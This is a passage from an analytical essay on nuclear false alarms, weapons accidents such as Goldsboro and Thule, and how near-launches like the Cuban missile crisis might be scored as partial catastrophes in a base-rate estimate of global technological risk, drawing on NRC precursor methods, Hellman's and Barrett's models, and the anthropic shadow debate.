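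Others have come to light in the same way. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, describes a threat assessment conference in June 1978 that lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced further records from 1977 to 1980. Opening every archive would not complete the list, because before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages that its own computers and communications equipment produced, although its staff thought this happened two or three times a year. People may also have kept quiet to avoid blame and protect their units' reputation, according to a catalogue of mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons.

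Later accounts have exaggerated some of these alarms. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that American bombers and missiles went on "full alert" in November 1979, and the Union of Concerned Scientists similarly says that their crews were preparing for war. According to Brown's memo, no nuclear forces did so. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the superpowers "geared up for nuclear annihilation" during four of these alarms, which considerably exaggerates at least the first two.

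The story of Brzezinski's phone call has probably changed the most. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, heard it from Brzezinski and put it in his memoirs. In his version, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski learned from a third call, one minute before he meant to ring the president, that it was a false alarm. Global Issues and the National Security Archive date this to 9 November 1979. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980, in an article with almost the same wording as the one on Global Issues.

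The June alarm fits the story better in most respects. It began shortly before 2:30 a.m., lasted half an hour, and showed 200 missiles and later 2,020. The November alarm lasted six minutes, which is hardly long enough for three calls. But Gates also blames exercise tapes, which belong to November, so he or Brzezinski probably merged the two alarms. If the story is roughly true, one of them was one phone call away from reaching the president, a higher level than the list of formal conferences suggests.

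Records from other countries are much thinner. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* lists an incident from January 1978, when a warning station at Irkutsk reported a Chinese missile heading for the Soviet Union. Staff preparing for a visit by a senior Communist Party official had switched on a simulator. The Americans made a similar mistake nearly two years later. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, has begun to document the Soviet incidents. With thousands of weapons ready for use at short notice, the Soviet Union presumably had about as many false alarms as the United States.

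Even less is public about the other nuclear states. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The accident became public because the missile crashed there and Pakistan complained.

Secrecy makes the known number of false alarms too low, and exaggeration makes some of the known cases look more dangerous than they were. These errors don't cancel out, because one affects the count and the other affects the estimated danger of each case. The missing cases are likely to be milder than the famous ones, at least in the United States, where an alarm that reached the president would have been hard to hide for forty years. Less is known about what Soviet leaders could have kept hidden.

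### Weapons accidents

Many catalogues of close calls also include accidents with the weapons themselves. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. One bomb went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion.

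Goldsboro was an extremely narrow escape from a local disaster. Even if the bomb had somehow killed everyone in North Carolina, about 4.6 million people, the toll would have been 0.15% of humanity. The accident is good evidence about how safely the Air Force handled its bombs, but little evidence about how close anyone came to launching them. The same is true of later errors, such as the 2007 flight in which an American bomber carried nuclear cruise missiles between two bases by mistake.

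An accidental nuclear explosion could still start a war if leaders mistook it for an attack. This was most likely at Thule in Greenland, the site of one of the main American warning radars. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres west of the air base there. The radar was farther away, on the other side of the base. The crash scattered plutonium over the ice but caused no nuclear explosion. If the plane had crashed near the radar and a bomb had gone off, NORAD could have lost contact with the station and detected a nuclear blast there at the same moment, roughly as it would have at the start of a Soviet attack. A forecaster scoring fission should therefore count Thule for the small chance of that mistake, and give Goldsboro almost no weight.

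## Turning near-launches into a number, and what it does to the estimate

The near-launches differ so much in danger that a forecaster would learn very little from counting them. October 1962 was the most dangerous, the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were probably the least, and the alarms of 1983 and 1995 fall in between. Able Archer is doubtful enough as a near-launch to leave out.

### Three possible scores

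The simplest score for fission is 0, because no nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who enters 0 treats fission like every other technology and doesn't have to guess how close an incident came to nuclear war. But this gives fission the same score as writing, which nobody thinks nearly caused a global catastrophe.

It would be hard to defend entering 1 for fission instead just because a catastrophe was possible. A base rate measures how often something actually happened. By the same reasoning, biotechnology would also have to score 1, and the result would be a count of technologies that could cause a catastrophe.

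A fraction represents how likely the catastrophe was. If someone plays Russian roulette once with one bullet in a six-shot revolver and survives, anyone estimating the danger of the game would still enter one-sixth rather than 0. Nobody knows the corresponding probability for nuclear weapons, but the near-launches are some of the best evidence for estimating it.

Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* makes the same argument with a coin. Each year since 1955 is a toss in which heads means nuclear war, and by the time he wrote there had been 66 tails in a row. If the coin had dropped straight onto tails every time, heads would seem very unlikely. But in 1962 it teetered on its edge, which is evidence that heads was a real possibility.

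His other example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst who looked only at crashes would have called Concorde perfectly safe before the crash, despite this worrying record of tyre failures.

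Using a fraction in the formula has a simple meaning. With fission as the 25th technology, a score of *q* gives (*q* + 0.5) / 26. That is exactly the average of the estimates for scores of 0 and 1, with a weight of *q* on the second:

(1 − *q*) × 0.5 / 26 + *q* × 1.5 / 26 = (*q* + 0.5) / 26

Using the fraction gives the average estimate we would get if the nuclear age could run again many times. A statistician could correctly object that the formula is for observed outcomes, and that fission's outcome was 0. But the average seems more useful to someone who wants to know how dangerous major technologies are, rather than how lucky people have been with them.

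### How nuclear regulators weigh a near miss

Engineers who run nuclear power stations have put numbers on near misses for decades. In 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to find the events most likely to have led to severe core damage if more things had gone wrong. It calls these events precursors.

Three Mile Island had a precursor of this kind. Eighteen months before the accident, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The incident did little harm because they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes and the reactor was running at low power. It would add nothing to a simple count of meltdowns.

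The regulator ranks a precursor by its conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already failed. Analysts take the failures that happened as certain and use normal failure rates for everything else. Suppose that a plant loses outside power, each of its two backup generators has a 2% chance of not starting, and the operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability is

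0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004

or 4 in 100,000. Real calculations are longer, and they have to allow for a single cause that disables several safeguards, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. For equipment that was out of service for a while, the analysts calculate how much the chance of core damage rose during that time.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage given that event is at least about one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) says that analysts reviewed 165 reports from plants in 2024, set aside 141 after an initial check, and found that nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. An inspection identified a tenth. One of the ten was a loss of outside power at a Texas reactor, with a conditional probability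 of 4 in a million.

A few events account for most of the risk. The regulator found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and Hunter reports that two of them made up about 65% of the total. The record from 1969 to 2005 is similarly lopsided. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions, of which 262 had more than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage and three had more than a one-in-ten chance. One of the three was the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which a worker started while using a candle to look for air leaks.

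The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme has mainly aimed to estimate the risk from all operating plants together, not from each plant. A forecaster scoring fission is trying to do something similar, but uses incidents instead of equipment failures to estimate the risk of a global catastrophe instead of core damage.

The method is sound, but the numbers that go into it are much worse for near-launches than for power plant failures. Engineers have tested backup generators thousands of times and know roughly how often they fail to start, but nobody knows how often a president who expects an attack would order a launch. Power companies also have to report failures to the regulator, whereas governments have kept many false alarms secret.

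### From incidents to a score

Let *q* be the chance that an incident would have led to a global catastrophe. The chance that it would not is 1 − *q*. If the incidents are independent, multiplying these together gives the chance of escaping all of them, and the score is the chance of not escaping:

score = 1 − (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ)

This is usually shortened to 1 − ∏(1 − *q*).

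Take the four false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 at 1% each, and the whole Cuban missile crisis as a single episode. The score then depends mostly on Cuba:

Cuba at 1%: 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.99 = 0.05

Cuba at 10%: 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 = 0.14

Cuba at 33%: 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.67 = 0.36

All of these inputs are illustrative. They resemble figures that people gave for the crisis, but those figures were often for something less than a global catastrophe, and *q* has to include every step leading to one.

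For a false alarm, someone might think that there was a 5% chance of the alarm reaching and convincing a leader, a 25% chance that the leader would launch before any bomb had landed, and an 80% chance that the resulting war would kill a tenth of humanity:

0.05 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.01

A figure of 1% could come from that. The first 5% seems too high for November 1979 and June 1980, when NORAD itself denied that there was an attack.

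The same care is necessary with Cuba. Hellman suggests a figure of around 25% for the chance that the submarine B-59 would have used its nuclear torpedo, since one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to. This is a very rough way to get a probability. In a later case, a confrontation between NATO and Russian troops at Pristina airport in 1999, he reasons from one general out of two and gets 50%. The figure for B-59 also relies on the more dramatic version of the story. But suppose it is right, and that there was then a 20% chance of escalation to a full war and a 50% chance that such a war in 1962 would have killed a tenth of humanity. The chance of a catastrophe from B-59 would be

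0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025

A 25% chance of a nuclear explosion at sea becomes a 2.5% chance of a global catastrophe. The total risk from the crisis would be higher because it included other dangerous incidents.

Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Using his lower figure as *q* assumes that any war would have become nuclear and killed a tenth of humanity, so 33% is an extreme value. Bundy's estimate of one in a hundred was for nuclear war, so his *q* for a global catastrophe would presumably have been below 1%. A value between 1% and 10% seems easier to defend than either extreme, though nobody can show that it is right.

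The false alarms affect the score much less. If each carried a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the middle score would fall from 0.14 to 0.10. Adding forty unknown alarms at 0.1% each would raise it from 0.14 to 0.17. A forecaster with limited time should use it to study October 1962, just as the regulator's analysts learn most from their two worst precursors.

If the incidents shared a weakness, such as leaders' readiness to launch on a warning, they would not be independent, and the true score would be somewhat lower.

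On the other hand, nuclear war might have begun on more than these five occasions. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) has a dataset of 60 incidents, including the Second World War. During border fighting with China in 1969, for example, Moscow told its embassy in Washington to find out how the United States would react to a Soviet nuclear attack. In 1982, British ships sailed for the Falklands War with nuclear depth charges on board, because removing them would have delayed the fleet. Most such cases probably deserve a very small *q*, but leaving them all out biases the score downwards. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, similarly thinks that close calls can help to set a lower bound on nuclear risk but cannot give a precise estimate.

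### Models of the yearly risk

Some researchers have tried to estimate the chance of nuclear war per year instead of scoring past incidents. Hellman published one of the first attempts in 2008. Hellman, in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, explains that a thorough analysis would have needed a large team, so he looked at only one way for a war to start, a crisis involving Cuba. He broke it into four steps and multiplied:

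- An event that could set off a crisis happens 6% of the time in a given year, or three times in fifty years.
- One in three of these events leads to a major crisis.
- Between 10% and 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.
- Between 10% and 50% of those uses lead to a full-scale war.

The lowest and highest results are

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

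Hellman treats this range as a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war. He compares it with the chance of a catastrophic failure at a modern reactor, which he puts at less than 0.0001% a year. By his figures, a person faces as much risk from nuclear deterrence as from living among 200 to 5,000 reactors.

The first two steps rest on three events: the 1962 crisis, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues point out that a slightly different history could easily have produced one such event or five, so these steps should have had ranges too. The last two steps are guesses informed by the 1962 crisis. Multiplying them gives a 1% to 25% chance that a crisis like that one ends in full-scale war. That range is nearly as wide as the disagreement among the people who were there.

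Hellman has since moved to a simpler method, ruling out rates that seem too high or too low. He thinks 10% a year is too high because the world would probably not have survived 66 years of it. He thinks 0.1% a year is too low because it would mean that the world could go on like this for about a thousand years. At one major crisis every 66 years, that would include about fifteen crises, and he thinks at least one would likely become a nuclear war. That leaves about 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. Over an 85-year lifetime, the chance of nuclear war would be 25% at the low end of that range and 92% at the high end.

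Hellman's upper limit is reasonable, but his lower limit of 0.1% a year is much less well supported than it looks. If each crisis has a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war in fifteen crises is 79%. If Bundy was right and each crisis has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one war is only 14%, and 0.1% a year would be too high. Someone who doubts that the Cuban crisis was very dangerous therefore has no reason to accept the lower limit.

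The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review for the US Defense Department, calls this method intuitive and worth investigating but says few people have tested it. The committee did not estimate the risk of nuclear war. It concluded that there is little direct evidence about how likely one is, and that for some parts of the problem analysts often have only experts' opinions. It also warned that new information can make an analyst less certain, for example by revealing another way for things to go wrong.

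*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models one danger in more detail, that American or Russian leaders would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they thought was a counterattack. The model follows an alarm up the levels of conference that American officers used. Its inputs include the number of alarms in American systems from 1977 to 1983 and the yearly chance of a major crisis, which ranges from 0% to 6%, with 2% most likely. Because many inputs are uncertain, the researchers ran the model 10,000 times with different values.

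| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Average yearly risk | Median | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only during a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The averages are well above the medians because a minority of runs gave very high risks. Even the narrower range, for launches at any time, extends from one war in about 5,000 years to one in about 14.

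The weakest part of the model is the last step, the leader's decision. For steps that had never ended in failure, Barrett's group started by assuming that every rate was equally likely. Under that assumption, after *n* cases without a launch, the average chance of a launch in the next case is 1 / (*n* + 2). The group knew of only one alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the formula gives a chance of one in three. That seems implausibly high as the chance that Yeltsin would have started a nuclear war over a single rocket, and a lower figure would reduce the results considerably.

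Barrett and colleagues accept that such methods are better at giving a range than a best estimate. They also say that their assumed chance of a crisis may be too high for the years after the Cold War, that their data were three decades old, and that they assumed the Russian system worked like the American one. On the other hand, the model leaves out many other ways a false alarm could lead to war.

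Such a model may be more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk in the model would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The comparison could be roughly right even if both figures are too high. The National Academies committee likewise thought relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones.

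Five years later, Baum and Barrett worked with de Neufville on a model of nuclear war as a whole. It has two main groups of scenarios, 14 in all. In one group a government decides to strike first, and in the other it wrongly believes it is already under attack. Baum and colleagues gave no probability, because they would have had to judge how close each of their 60 incidents came to war. They noted that experts disagree about this, citing Lewis's Chatham House report on one side and Tertrais on the other. They thought any figure would involve considerable guesswork and probably be quite wrong.

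They also explain why a forecaster can't simply count nuclear wars. One in 72 years suggests a rate of 1.4% a year, but that war began before anyone had nuclear weapons, and when the United States used them, nobody could retaliate in kind.

A yearly rate implies a score for the whole period. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years ago, and if the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of at least one would have been

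1 − 0.99⁷⁷ = 0.54

Hellman's 2008 range gives fission a score of 0.02 to 0.32. His later figure of 1% a year gives about 0.5, or a little lower after allowing for wars that would have killed less than a tenth of humanity. This is well above the 0.14 from the five episodes. Part of the gap could come from dangers that the five episodes leave out, but 1% a year could also be too high.

### How little 77 quiet years prove

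Several quite different levels of risk could easily have produced 77 years without a nuclear war between the great powers, the record that people who trust nuclear deterrence often cite.

| Risk per year | Chance of 77 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

If the risk were 1% a year, the world would have had nearly an even chance of avoiding a nuclear catastrophe so far. A risk of 0.1% a year would make that record only about twice as likely. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally plausible should now assign a probability of about two-thirds to 0.1% and one-third to 1%, which is still plenty of reason to worry.

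At the usual 95% confidence level, 77 years without a nuclear war do rule out a constant risk above 3.8% a year. Barrett's group ran the same test on the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and could reject only rates above 8%, well above their own average estimate of 2%.

The true risk varied over time. In 1949 the Soviet Union had hardly any bombs and could not have killed a tenth of humanity, and October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months. This makes the record a little weaker as evidence, because if the risk comes mainly from rare crises, there have been few occasions when it could have led to catastrophe. The Cuban crisis is the only one of its severity so far, and we can infer little from it about whether people would survive another.

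### Fragility or working safeguards

Counting near-launches cannot settle whether the world was lucky or the safeguards worked. Under the rule that Barrett's group used, the 147 harmless alarms in the Senate report put the chance that the next alarm leads to a launch at 1 in 149, or 0.7%. With only four alarms, the same rule would give 1 in 6. A larger number of harmless alarms therefore lowers the estimated risk of each one, but that risk also applies to more alarms. The rule predicts about one mistaken launch in the next 147 alarms if there have been 147 so far, and about two-thirds of a launch in the next four if there have been four. Both predictions are far too high, and they come almost entirely from the prior.

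The same thing happened in the 2013 model. When Barrett and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion, because fewer past alarms meant less evidence that officers could be trusted to dismiss one.

A better guide is whether the thing that stopped an incident would stop a similar one. The sensor checks of 1979 and 1980 were routine, so they are good evidence of a working safeguard, at least in peacetime. A blocked stairway like the one on B-59 can't be relied on to stop another incident, so that one deserves a larger *q*.

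Kennedy's and Khrushchev's restraint falls somewhere between these, because other leaders could have behaved differently. Hellman notes that Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy had a week to change his mind because he persuaded newspapers to hold the story. Hellman doubts that a president could do that today.

People also learn from near misses. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after 1962, and NORAD changed its messages and error checks after 1980. These changes are a reason to expect less danger in future, but they do not lower the score, which measures past danger.

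### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers argue that the record of past disasters misleads us because only survivors can read it. Survivors always find a past without a catastrophe that killed everyone, whether the risk was high or low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper. Baum and colleagues cite that paper when they suggest that the true chance of nuclear war is probably higher than the historical record implies.

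Imagine a thousand planets like ours, each with a 1% chance a year of a war that kills everyone. After 77 years, about 460 would still have inhabitants. If the risk were 0.1% a year, about 930 would. In both cases, no surviving planet would have had such a war. The shadow argument is that we can't tell from our history which group our planet belongs to, so the absence of such a war should not reassure us.

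Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) and argues that the shadow does not create the bias that others have claimed. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie illustrates the critics' case. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, because survival is much more likely if they did. In the same way, a planet is about twice as likely to survive 77 years at an annual risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so its inhabitants may count their survival as evidence for the lower risk.

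The critics seem to be right, at least for someone who would have assigned probabilities to both levels of risk beforehand and now learns that humanity has survived. Defenders of the shadow would reply that we should reason as if we were bound to find ourselves among the survivors. Whether we should depends on how to treat one's own existence as evidence, which philosophers still dispute.

The dispute matters mainly for extinction. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave the other nine-tenths alive to put it on a list. Suppose that the risk was 1% a year, so that 46% of planets had no such war, and that each of the others had one war and lost a tenth of its people. If we ignore later births, the share of all survivors who would look back on a quiet record is

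0.46 / (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.9) = 49%

That is hardly different from 46%. If the war had killed 80%, as in the worst famine scenario, the share would be 81%, and the shadow would be large enough to matter. So the argument gives little reason to correct a base rate of global catastrophe, unless nearly all such catastrophes would be far worse than the threshold.

Survival so far is at best weak evidence that the risk is low, whether or not the anthropic shadow argument is right. If survival counts as evidence, it favours a risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only two to one. If it doesn't, the forecaster has to rely even more on evidence such as near-launches, which leave people alive to describe them.

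### What each score does to the estimate

The table applies the formula to two lists. The first is the standard list with fission added as a 25th technology. The second is the list of ten categories of frightening inventions that Freitas-Groff used in one estimate of extinction risk, assuming one of the ten already includes nuclear weapons. None of the ten has caused extinction or a global catastrophe, so the arithmetic is the same for both.

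| Score for fission | What it stands for | Standard list plus fission (25) | List of frightening inventions (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No catastrophe happened | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | Cuba at 1%, four false alarms at 1% each | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.14 | Cuba at 10%, the same false alarms | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.36 | Cuba at 33%, the same false alarms | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| 1 | A catastrophe was possible | 5.8% | 13.6% |

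The estimates use the unrounded scores. The middle row, for example, is (0.1355 + 0.5) / 26 = 2.4%.

Without fission the standard list gives 2.0%, so adding fission with a score of 0 slightly lowers the estimate. A score of 0.02 leaves it unchanged, since 0.52 / 26 is exactly 2.0%. For anyone who thinks the whole nuclear age has carried more than a 2% chance of a global catastrophe, adding fission raises the estimate.

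Counting near-launches does not raise the estimate very much. Moving from a score of 0 to 0.36, which already assumes an extremely dangerous Cuban crisis, raises the long list's estimate from 1.9% to 3.3%. Hellman's 1% a year gives a score of 0.54, which would raise it to 4.0%. Choosing the short list instead of the long one multiplies the estimate by about 2.4 whatever the score is, so the choice of list probably deserves more thought than how dangerous the Cuban crisis was.

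The estimate also depends on the prior. If a forecaster starts by treating every rate as equally likely, the long-list estimate for a score of 0.14 would be 4.2% instead of 2.4%.

The table also assumes that every other technology scores exactly 0, which is its most doubtful assumption. If biotechnology scored 0.05 because of the Soviet smallpox programme, the long-list estimate would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If each of the other 24 technologies scored 0.01, it would rise by 0.9 points, more than the effect of raising fission's score from 0 to 0.14. A score of 0.01 is clearly too high for the wheel or the three-masted ship, but it may be too low for biotechnology.
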